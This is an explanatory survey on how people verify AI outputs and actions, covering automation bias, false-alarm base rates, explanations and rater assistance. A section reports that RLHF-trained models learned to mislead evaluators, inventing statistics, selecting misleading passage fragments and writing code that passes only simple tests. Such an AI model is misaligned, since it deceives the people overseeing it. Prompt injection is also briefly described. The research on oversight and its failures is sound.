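# Interfaces for checking AI systems: how people verify an AI's actions and data, and how well it works

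## What it means to check an AI system, and why people often do not

People who use or supervise AI systems regularly have to decide whether an answer or warning is right, an action is safe or a picture is genuine, usually with little to go on beyond what the interface shows. For example, a chatbot may give an answer with links to its sources, or hospital software may warn that a patient is getting worse. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as running commands or using websites over many steps, may ask for permission to delete a folder. A photograph may carry a label stating where it came from.

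Research on interfaces for checking AI systems has no settled name. It draws on computer security for the idea of integrity, which means roughly that data and actions are correct, unaltered, authorised and truthfully reported. Much of what researchers know about people who watch a machine do the work comes from the psychology of automation, which developed around cockpits and industrial control rooms. Researchers repeatedly find that people who can check a machine often don't, partly through inattention and partly as a fairly sensible response to rare errors and time-consuming checks.

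### Integrity of data and of actions

*The Age of Integrity*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), defines integrity in a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, data has integrity if nobody has tampered with it in storage or in transit. Deleting an allergy note from a medical record, for example, is an integrity attack. In the broad sense, data has integrity if it is correct from collection to deletion, through every use and change. This sense covers honest mistakes as well as attacks. Schneier counts both the undo button and rebooting a computer to a known good state as integrity measures.

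Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, divide the broad sense into four areas and give a failure for each:

- Input: the data entering a system is genuine and of good quality. In 2021 a single mistaken command, which automated checks missed, took Facebook down worldwide.
- Processing: the system turns inputs into outputs correctly. In 2003 a control-room process failed to refresh properly, and the blackout that followed affected 55 million people in the United States and Canada.
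- Storage: information stays correct while a system keeps and transmits it. In 2023 a corrupted database file forced the US aviation regulator to halt all departing flights.
- Context: information flows only where the norms of the setting allow. A smart speaker that turns family conversation into an advertising profile breaks this condition even if it recorded every word accurately.

AI systems are vulnerable in all four areas, especially on the input side. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page, and an AI assistant that reads them treats them as commands from its user. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Schneier and Raghavan (2025) point out that an agent has to read untrusted material to be useful, so it can interpret everything accurately and still produce a corrupt result.

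Checking an agent's actions, as well as its data, involves three questions. Was the action authorised? Did the agent do what it reports having done? Was the action based on sound data? A person who asks only one of these questions will miss the failures that the other two would catch. Suppose an agent has the job of paying a supplier's invoice. It might pay a second invoice that nobody had approved. It might report a payment that never went through. Or it might pay the approved sum and report the payment truthfully, but send the money to an account number from a forged email.

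People still have to check the work they delegate to an agent. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), someone has to set the limits of the agent's authority before it starts, the system has to keep enough evidence while it runs for a person to notice trouble and step in, and someone has to validate the result and repair unintended effects afterwards. The paper describes two ways this goes wrong. The user may get a concise result for work that involved many steps, several sources of data and a few policy boundaries. Or the system that acted may also write the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that justify the action, so the person checks the agent's work against the agent's own account of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that output review cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they run.

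An interface for checking therefore has to show evidence, direct attention to the cases that need it, and let the person stop or undo the action. These functions fit the framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), in which successful error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Each function is of little use without the others. Even perfect evidence that an email contains a mistake doesn't help if the email has already been sent, and people can't make good use of a stop button unless they know when to press it.

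### Watching a machine that is usually right

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of this difficulty in process plants and on flight decks, where operators had gone from controlling equipment by hand to monitoring it. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log didn't solve the problem either, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

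Bainbridge's deeper point is that even a perfectly attentive operator can't verify the computer's decisions in real time. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A review three decades later, *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30*, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

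Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished three failures in the use of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance and explains why misuse does not always come from too much trust. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or doubt a system but use it because there is no alternative. Over-trust, in this account,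 is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and over-reliance is accepting a wrong output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) concludes from this distinction that researchers should measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do.

Lee and See also describe several ways in which people's trust can fail to match a machine's capabilities. People can trust it too much or too little overall, which is poor calibration. Large differences in capability can produce only small differences in trust. People can also trust the whole system when only some functions deserve it, as when a user trusts a chatbot equally for grammar and for case law. Lee and See therefore advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

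People can know that an automated aid makes mistakes and still fail to check it. In an experiment for NASA, reported in Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events, and participants who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. On six occasions the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, and participants followed it 3.92 times on average.

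Skitka calls the misses omission errors and the wrongly followed directives commission errors. Both are signs of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, even though the aid made people worse at catching its failures. Participants guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it too much even though they trusted it too little, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that over-reliance is simply too much trust.

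These were students on a fairly simple task, but *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, concludes that automation bias also affects experts and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Changing the task seems to help more than changing the instructions. Lee and See report that people whose only job was to monitor caught almost all failures, while people who had other tasks alongside a highly reliable system caught far fewer, even when they were experienced pilots. In one study they review, ten minutes of doing the monitoring by hand substantially improved later detection.

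### Why most warnings are false

When people can't watch everything an AI agent does, a detector can flag the actions they should check, but most of its warnings can be false if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 108 warnings, or 1 in 12, would be correct.

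The University of Texas lecture *Intrusion Detection* applies the same numbers to attacks on a computer network. Many people guess that a warning from a "90% accurate" detector is about 90% likely to be true. The guess leaves out the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly bad before any warning appears. In general, if the base rate is *p*, the detector catches a share *d* of bad cases and flags a share *f* of good ones, the share of warnings that are true is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

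| Setting | True warnings per 1,000 actions | False warnings per 1,000 actions | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 | 99 | 1 in 12 |
| Detector catches every dangerous action | 10 | 99 | 1 in 11 |
| Detector flags 1% of safe actions, not 10% | 9 | 9.9 | about 1 in 2 |
| Only 0.1% of actions are dangerous | 0.9 | 99.9 | 1 in 112 |

Reducing false flags helps a great deal, while detecting more of the real danger barely helps. This is why Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. The last row shows that if developers make an agent ten times safer without changing the detector, the detector's warnings become almost useless.

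Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same argument about cars. Collisions are so rare that even if an alarm is sensitive and has a low false-positive rate, most of its warnings will be false. Operators learn this from experience, and Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that they often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all. Human-factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) notes that designers don't always realise how much it can reduce the benefit of the alarm. In hospitals, and increasingly elsewhere, people call it alert fatigue, a decline in attention when warnings are frequent and mostly false or unimportant.

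A detector like the one in the example is still informative. A warning raises the chance that an action is dangerous from 1% to about 8%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1%. Someone who checked only the 108 flagged actions would examine nine of the ten dangerous ones, with about a ninth of the work of checking all 1,000. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much effort each check takes and how much harm a mistake would cause.

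### When a check is worth making

A simple rule covers most of it. A check pays when

chance of error × chance of finding it × loss > cost of the check.

If an AI system errs 2% of the time and a reviewer finds half of the errors, a check prevents a loss one time in a hundred. A check that takes $3 of the reviewer's time is therefore worth making only if the loss would be more than $300. The check is worth $1 when the potential loss is $100, and $10 when it is $1,000.

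*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a decision that weighs the effort of review against its benefit, and argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequence of a missed defect feels remote. The experiments it draws on support this, since participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. Lee and See mention a similar interpretation of the older monitoring studies, that operators who look only occasionally at a reliable machine may be reasonably balancing the effort of looking against the probability of failure.

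A reviewer and their employer can disagree about whether a check is worthwhile. If a mistake costs the firm $1,000 but the reviewer bears only $100 of that, the reviewer will skip some checks that the firm would want done. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of the same choice, separates the worker's interests from the institution's for this sort of reason. It also models how deeply to check. A quick look finds the obvious errors with little effort, while recomputing the answer independently or consulting an expert finds more but takes progressively more effort. Because the returns also diminish, a sensible worker checks more deeply only until the added effort outweighs the benefit. If even a quick look isn't worth the effort, the best choice is not to check. The model also includes the effort of redoing the task after finding an error, which the simple rule leaves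 out.

An interface can change every term in the inequality except, usually, the loss. Cutting the cost of the check from $3 to 50 cents makes it worthwhile even when the loss is only $100. Raising the reviewer's success rate from 50% to 90% does not, because the check still costs $3 and is then worth only $1.80. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool which copies fields out of documents is worth using even if people review everything it produces, since comparing a field with its source is quick. Where checking costs nearly as much as deciding, as in work that depends on judgement, the tool is not worth using if people review all its output.

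Directing reviewers' attention makes checking more worthwhile by pointing them to actions that are more likely to be wrong. The detector described earlier gives warnings that are true 1 time in 12. If a reviewer finds half of the problems and the loss from a problem is $100, checking a flagged action is worth about $4.17, more than the $3 it costs. Checking an unflagged one is worth about 6 cents. A warning that is false 11 times in 12 can therefore still be worth checking, though people learn from experience to stop believing this. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) takes the same approach to long tasks, placing confirmations where they matter most. It suggests for future work that high-stakes actions should get a mandatory checkpoint whatever the system's estimated accuracy.

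The rule assumes that a reviewer's chance of finding an error is fixed, but as Bainbridge pointed out, skill decays without practice. If a system improves until it errs 0.2% of the time, a check that guards against a $1,000 loss is worth $1, and a rational reviewer stops checking. After a year without checking, the reviewer may be much worse at finding the remaining errors, including the rare one that costs $100,000. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

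### How studies measure checking

To find out whether people check well, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant errors and see who finds them. Skitka's silent aid and false directives were planted errors. Each decision in such a study falls into one of four cells.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
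| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a test of error-catching has to measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors. Otherwise, someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score despite being useless as a reviewer. Studies don't always measure both. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance and found that 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance.

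A person who accepts an AI's correct answer may have recognised that it was correct, may have reached the same answer unaided, or may accept every answer the AI gives. To help separate these possibilities, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. The informative cases are those where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Researchers count how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

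An approval rate doesn't show how carefully someone reviews an AI's actions. If 20 of 1,000 actions are wrong, a careful reviewer who refuses only those 20 has an approval rate of 98%. A careless reviewer who refuses 20 actions at random has the same rate, but usually approves at least 19 of the wrong ones. A high approval rate for a coding agent's requests could therefore come from attentive review of a good agent or from habitual clicking. A low rate isn't proof of careful review either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent correction doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends that auditors look at the reasons for rejections, the time spent on reviews and individual cases.

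Time and confidence are useful mainly in combination with the four cells. An approval that arrives faster than anyone could read the request is good evidence that nobody read it, but a slow one may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted. Confidence that rises after a person sees the AI's advice is worrying if accuracy doesn't rise with it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single accept-or-reject score is too crude for chatbots, whose answers may be partly right. It proposes tracking what people do to verify an answer, such as clicking on its sources, and how much of the text they keep in their own work.

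Seeding can also test an organisation's entire system of review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all their agents' activity and report the share that neither automated monitors nor people identify. The paper uses an estimate of 50 to 100 million agent transcripts a week, of which people review one in a million or fewer, so planting flaws only in the transcripts people read would not measure how many are missed in the rest.

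Planting errors introduces its own distortions. The errors have to be common enough to count, so a participant may meet far more of them than a real user would, and people search harder when there is more to find. Bainbridge advised against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. The choice of participants also matters. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that seven simulated the AI system. A crowd worker on an unfamiliar task loses very little if an answer is wrong, and so, by the rule above, has little reason to check it.

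## Explanations and forced pauses in AI advice

In the simplest case of checking, an AI system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. For example, a bank's software might recommend refusing a loan, and a loan officer makes the final decision. For years, the standard proposal for helping the officer was to have the software show how it reached each recommendation. Proponents expected that people would then notice bad reasoning and overrule the recommendation.

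The explanations tested in experiments on explainable AI mostly show how much each input counted towards the result. Software might list income and age with a weight beside each, or highlight the words that led it to classify a hotel review as fake. These explanations mostly didn't help people as expected. People who saw them often accepted wrong recommendations as readily as people who saw only the recommendation, and in some experiments more readily.

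### Making people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely read each explanation closely, that they instead form a general impression of how good the AI is, and that the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. They tried a remedy from medicine, cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision and make the person think. Examples include checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis.

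In one experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. They were advised by a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised on the plate and gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour match for four replacements. In some rounds, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. Other rounds used one of three forced pauses. Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image.

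| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice after a forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The pauses more than tripled the share of right answers on questions the AI got wrong, and the three kinds worked about equally well. But people who had to pause still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

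The pauses made no real difference to accuracy over all questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, and a 19-point gain on those alone would have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by one. This implies that the pauses lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to about 67%, though the margins of error make both figures rough.

Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off: people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The evidence for this is a bit thin. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forced pauses as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also reported slightly less trust (3.72 against 3.91) and less wish to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. The better evidence is a correlation between trusting or liking the system more and doing worse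 when it was wrong. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its replacement, the pauses significantly improved performance when the advice was wrong only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

### Making the check cheaper

Forced pauses may be unnecessary if the explanation saves enough work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, as in the cost-of-checking rule. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a whole passage to check an AI's argument about it might as well answer the question alone or accept the AI's answer unchecked. Explanations should therefore help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

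They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, using mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

The highlighted path had no measurable effect on over-reliance in mazes on 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 grids, but it reduced over-reliance in 50 by 50 mazes, which are laborious to solve alone. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") contain the same information as a highlighted path but are tedious to trace, and people who got them over-relied as much as people who got no explanation. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants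 who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

Mazes are a favourable case for explanations, though. The researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible fault, which a real system can't guarantee. The blue path is even more artificial, because software that could detect where its path crossed a wall could have found another path.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

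*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Its standard for improvement is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

They compare the useful cases to a class of mathematical problems in which finding a solution may take extremely long but checking one is quick. For example, it can be very hard to colour a large network with three colours so that no two neighbours match, but anyone can check a finished colouring link by link. A maze solution is also easy to check when the path is highlighted. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. Highlighted phrases in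 a film review are much weaker evidence of the reviewer's overall opinion, since a reviewer can praise the special effects for half a page and still conclude that the film was terrible.

An explanation can be completely faithful to how the AI reached its answer and still be useless to the person deciding. Fok and Weld describe two ways this happens. The AI may be wrong for a reason that looks credible, so the explanation reassures people about a wrong answer. Or the AI may be right for a bad reason, which can lead people to reject a correct answer. People who don't reject it still have to solve the problem from scratch. Some answers, such as a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, can't be verified by any means when the decision is made.

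Fok and Weld tested the theory on 29 tasks from published studies. The explanation allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence also achieved it. The pattern is striking, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were published.

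The experiments above suggest that verifiability is necessary but not enough. In the meal study, the AI's mistakes all came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen that the rice, for example, was missing. Even with this explanation, people found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Written maze directions could also be checked, but they didn't help. Fok and Weld allow for such results by treating verification as a matter of degree that depends on how much effort it takes and how willing the person is to do it. This makes their theory quite close to that of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

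*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches by leaving out part of the explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone got a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, though performance varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Presumably a partial explanation shortens the search for a solution but still requires people to think about the problem.

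It is unclear whether such effects last, because researchers have mostly tested forcing within single sessions, as De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. Over time, people could easily start looking at their phones during a 30-second wait. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) consider forcing in a newer setting, the plans that generative AI tools show users before carrying out long tasks.

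### Statements about honesty and bias

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, because it judges people by outcomes they couldn't have known. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the AI happens to be wrong. The usual definition counts this as over-reliance. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right.

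*Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024), a study from Delft University of Technology, used a related measure. Its 160 participants estimated the calories in plates of food with the help of an AI agent, choosing for each plate whether to rely on themselves or on the agent. Their trust counted as appropriate if they correctly judged which of the two performed better and chose to rely on that one.

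In this study, integrity means moral integrity, or keeping to principles that others find acceptable. A baseline explanation gave the agent's data source, calorie total and answer in about 55 words. Three other versions were more than twice as long, and each appealed to a principle. The honesty version began "I think it is important to be honest" and described how sure the agent was. The transparency version described how the agent reached its answer. The fairness version disclosed possible bias. For an Indian curry, it stated that the people who labelled the ingredients all came from western countries and none was listed as a chef.

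The disclosures of bias produced appropriate trust more often than the honesty or transparency versions. The honesty version was best at building and restoring the trust people reported, but people chose better with the disclosures of bias. In the published example, all three versions gave the same confidence of 62.5%, so stated confidence doesn't seem to explain the difference.

A likelier explanation is that the disclosure about the curry's labellers gives people a specific reason to doubt one answer. A declaration of honesty doesn't, because software can display one even when its other output is false. The disclosure doesn't let anyone verify the calorie count, so people can apparently make better choices about when to rely on an AI even when they can't check its answer. People who make the verifiability argument tend to overlook this.

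### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To pool studies that used different scales, it expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

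| Experiments | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing or making images | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

Performance fell on decision tasks and seems to have risen on creation tasks. The gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

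Whether people and an AI do better together than either does separately depends most on which is better alone. One team in the collection ran the same experimental design on several tasks, including two where the AI alone was 73% accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

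The same researchers have since automated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to find the studies, screen them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none in the earlier collection. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, this time by 0.53. Where researchers also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

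This time, explanations are associated with larger gains over people working alone. Explanations from generative AI may be more useful than lists of weighted inputs, but this result doesn't show that people are checking better. If an AI is more accurate than the person, an explanation that persuades the person to accept everything will also raise their score. Fok and Weld interpreted many of the older positive results this way. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory and warn that it can't separate the effect of explanations from other features of the same experiments.

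On this evidence, a firm that cared only about average accuracy would often do better to let either the person or the AI decide alone, whichever is more accurate. It could also divide the work between them, which was associated with better results on both comparisons in the 2026 analysis.

### Helping people who rate AI output

AI developers pay people, known as raters, to judge whether a model's outputs are accurate and safe, and they use the ratings to train and test models. As the outputs get longer and harder to judge, developers want AI to help the raters without taking over their judgement.

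*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared human raters with an AI fact-checker that searched the web. Both judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's model, were accurate. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual raters 75.1%, and the raters' majority vote 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

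The researchers then gave raters AI help with the hard sentences. The fact-checker produced search results, verbatim quotations from web pages, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. Nine groups of raters each saw a different version of this material, and a tenth group worked without it. Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict were up to 86% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, even though the interface had warned them that the verdict could be incorrect.

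Showing only the search results and quotations worked best. Raters can check a sentence against a quotation, whereas a verdict mostly gives them something to agree with. Accuracy rose to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be chance). It was the only one of the nine versions to significantly improve overall accuracy. With majority votes from raters who had this help, the whole process reached 91.3% accuracy. These results are better evidence for the verifiability argument than the maze results, because the sentences and the AI's mistakes were real.

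The benefit disappeared as the raters improved. In a later round, with a more practised pool, unaided accuracy over all the sentences was 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than they were with no help.

Another idea is to show people several possible answers. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises forced pauses because they still give people information only about the machine's own answer. Jain and colleagues tried an alternative in which the AI argued for both opposing verdicts. This didn't help raters when the AI's own verdict was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and they may have ignored the arguments.

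Two studies tested AI help on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on safety-related tasks, such as recognising deception or unsafe plans by an AI agent. Some raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Others worked through the task in smaller parts, most of which Gemini had already filled in.

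| Help given to raters | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8 points | +2.5 points, not significant |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | about +15 points | significantly worse |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, not significant |
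| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Task split into parts, mostly pre-filled (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

In every row, the help works mainly when the AI is right, which is when a second opinion is least needed. Average accuracy can hide this. In the study by Shi and colleagues, splitting up the task raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Unaided raters also recognised 89.7% of an agent's detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for those given three candidates and 84.9% for those given the divided task. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of raters could account for some of the gap.

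Unaided raters were right and Claude Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always choosing correctly between their answers would in principle have raised the score from 65.3% for the model alone to 78.0%. In practice, it is hard to identify those items. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with models. On average, even the best rule for choosing between person and model scored 0.3 points lower than relying on the better of the two throughout. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone. Jain and colleagues' method worked, but it depended on an AI whose confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, and it seems not to carry over easily to other tasks.

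The three candidates shown to raters often included the right answer. When the model's top choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. The wrong answers seem to have looked better to these raters, who weren't deferring to the model's ranking because the interface hid it and shuffled the order.

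### Training that makes errors persuasive

A common training method may make wrong answers look better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This rewards outputs that people approve of, whether or not they are correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two models that were small even by 2024 standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

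Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes much harder to catch. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. These shares rose even though evaluators put in at least as much effort after training. They still used the full three minutes on the passages, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

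Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were consistent. It invented statistics that evaluators found convincing and picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Programs written by the trained model were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and the programs tended to pass the few simple tests that people wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

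These results are from 2024, with tight time limits and models far weaker than today's. The researchers also used a stand-in for human approval, rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests in the set. Still, when they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

The finding complicates the case for showing evidence. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that their quotations were verbatim, which rules out invented statistics but not misleading selections from a real page. The finding also means that the experiments with simulated AI may overstate how well people catch AI mistakes. Researchers designed the missing ingredients and the paths through maze walls, so no training process had selected these mistakes for their ability to get past a reader.

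## Source links and confidence marks in chatbot answers

When a chatbot cites a web page, readers can compare its answer with something the model didn't write. Training can make a model's arguments more persuasive, but it can't change the text of an encyclopedia or a court's website. The model still chooses which page to cite and how to describe it, so a link mostly protects readers who open it and check. Few people have time to do that for every claim, so some interfaces also show how confident the system is, for example by colouring doubtful figures or adding "I'm not sure". Readers can then check the weakest claims first.

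### What it takes to check a citation

To check a cited claim, a reader has to:

1. open the source, which shows whether it exists
2. find the passage that deals with the claim
3. judge whether the passage supports the claim as the chatbot worded it
4. notice anything important that the answer left out

The checks usually get harder down the list. A simple program can test whether a link works, and searching the page for a key word often finds the passage. Judging whether the passage supports the answer takes close reading and sometimes expertise. Omissions are hardest to notice because the cited page may not mention the missing fact. For example, someone in Scotland might ask a chatbot what an NHS prescription costs and get the English charge, with a link to an official page. The page exists and states that charge, but it may not mention that prescriptions are free in Scotland.

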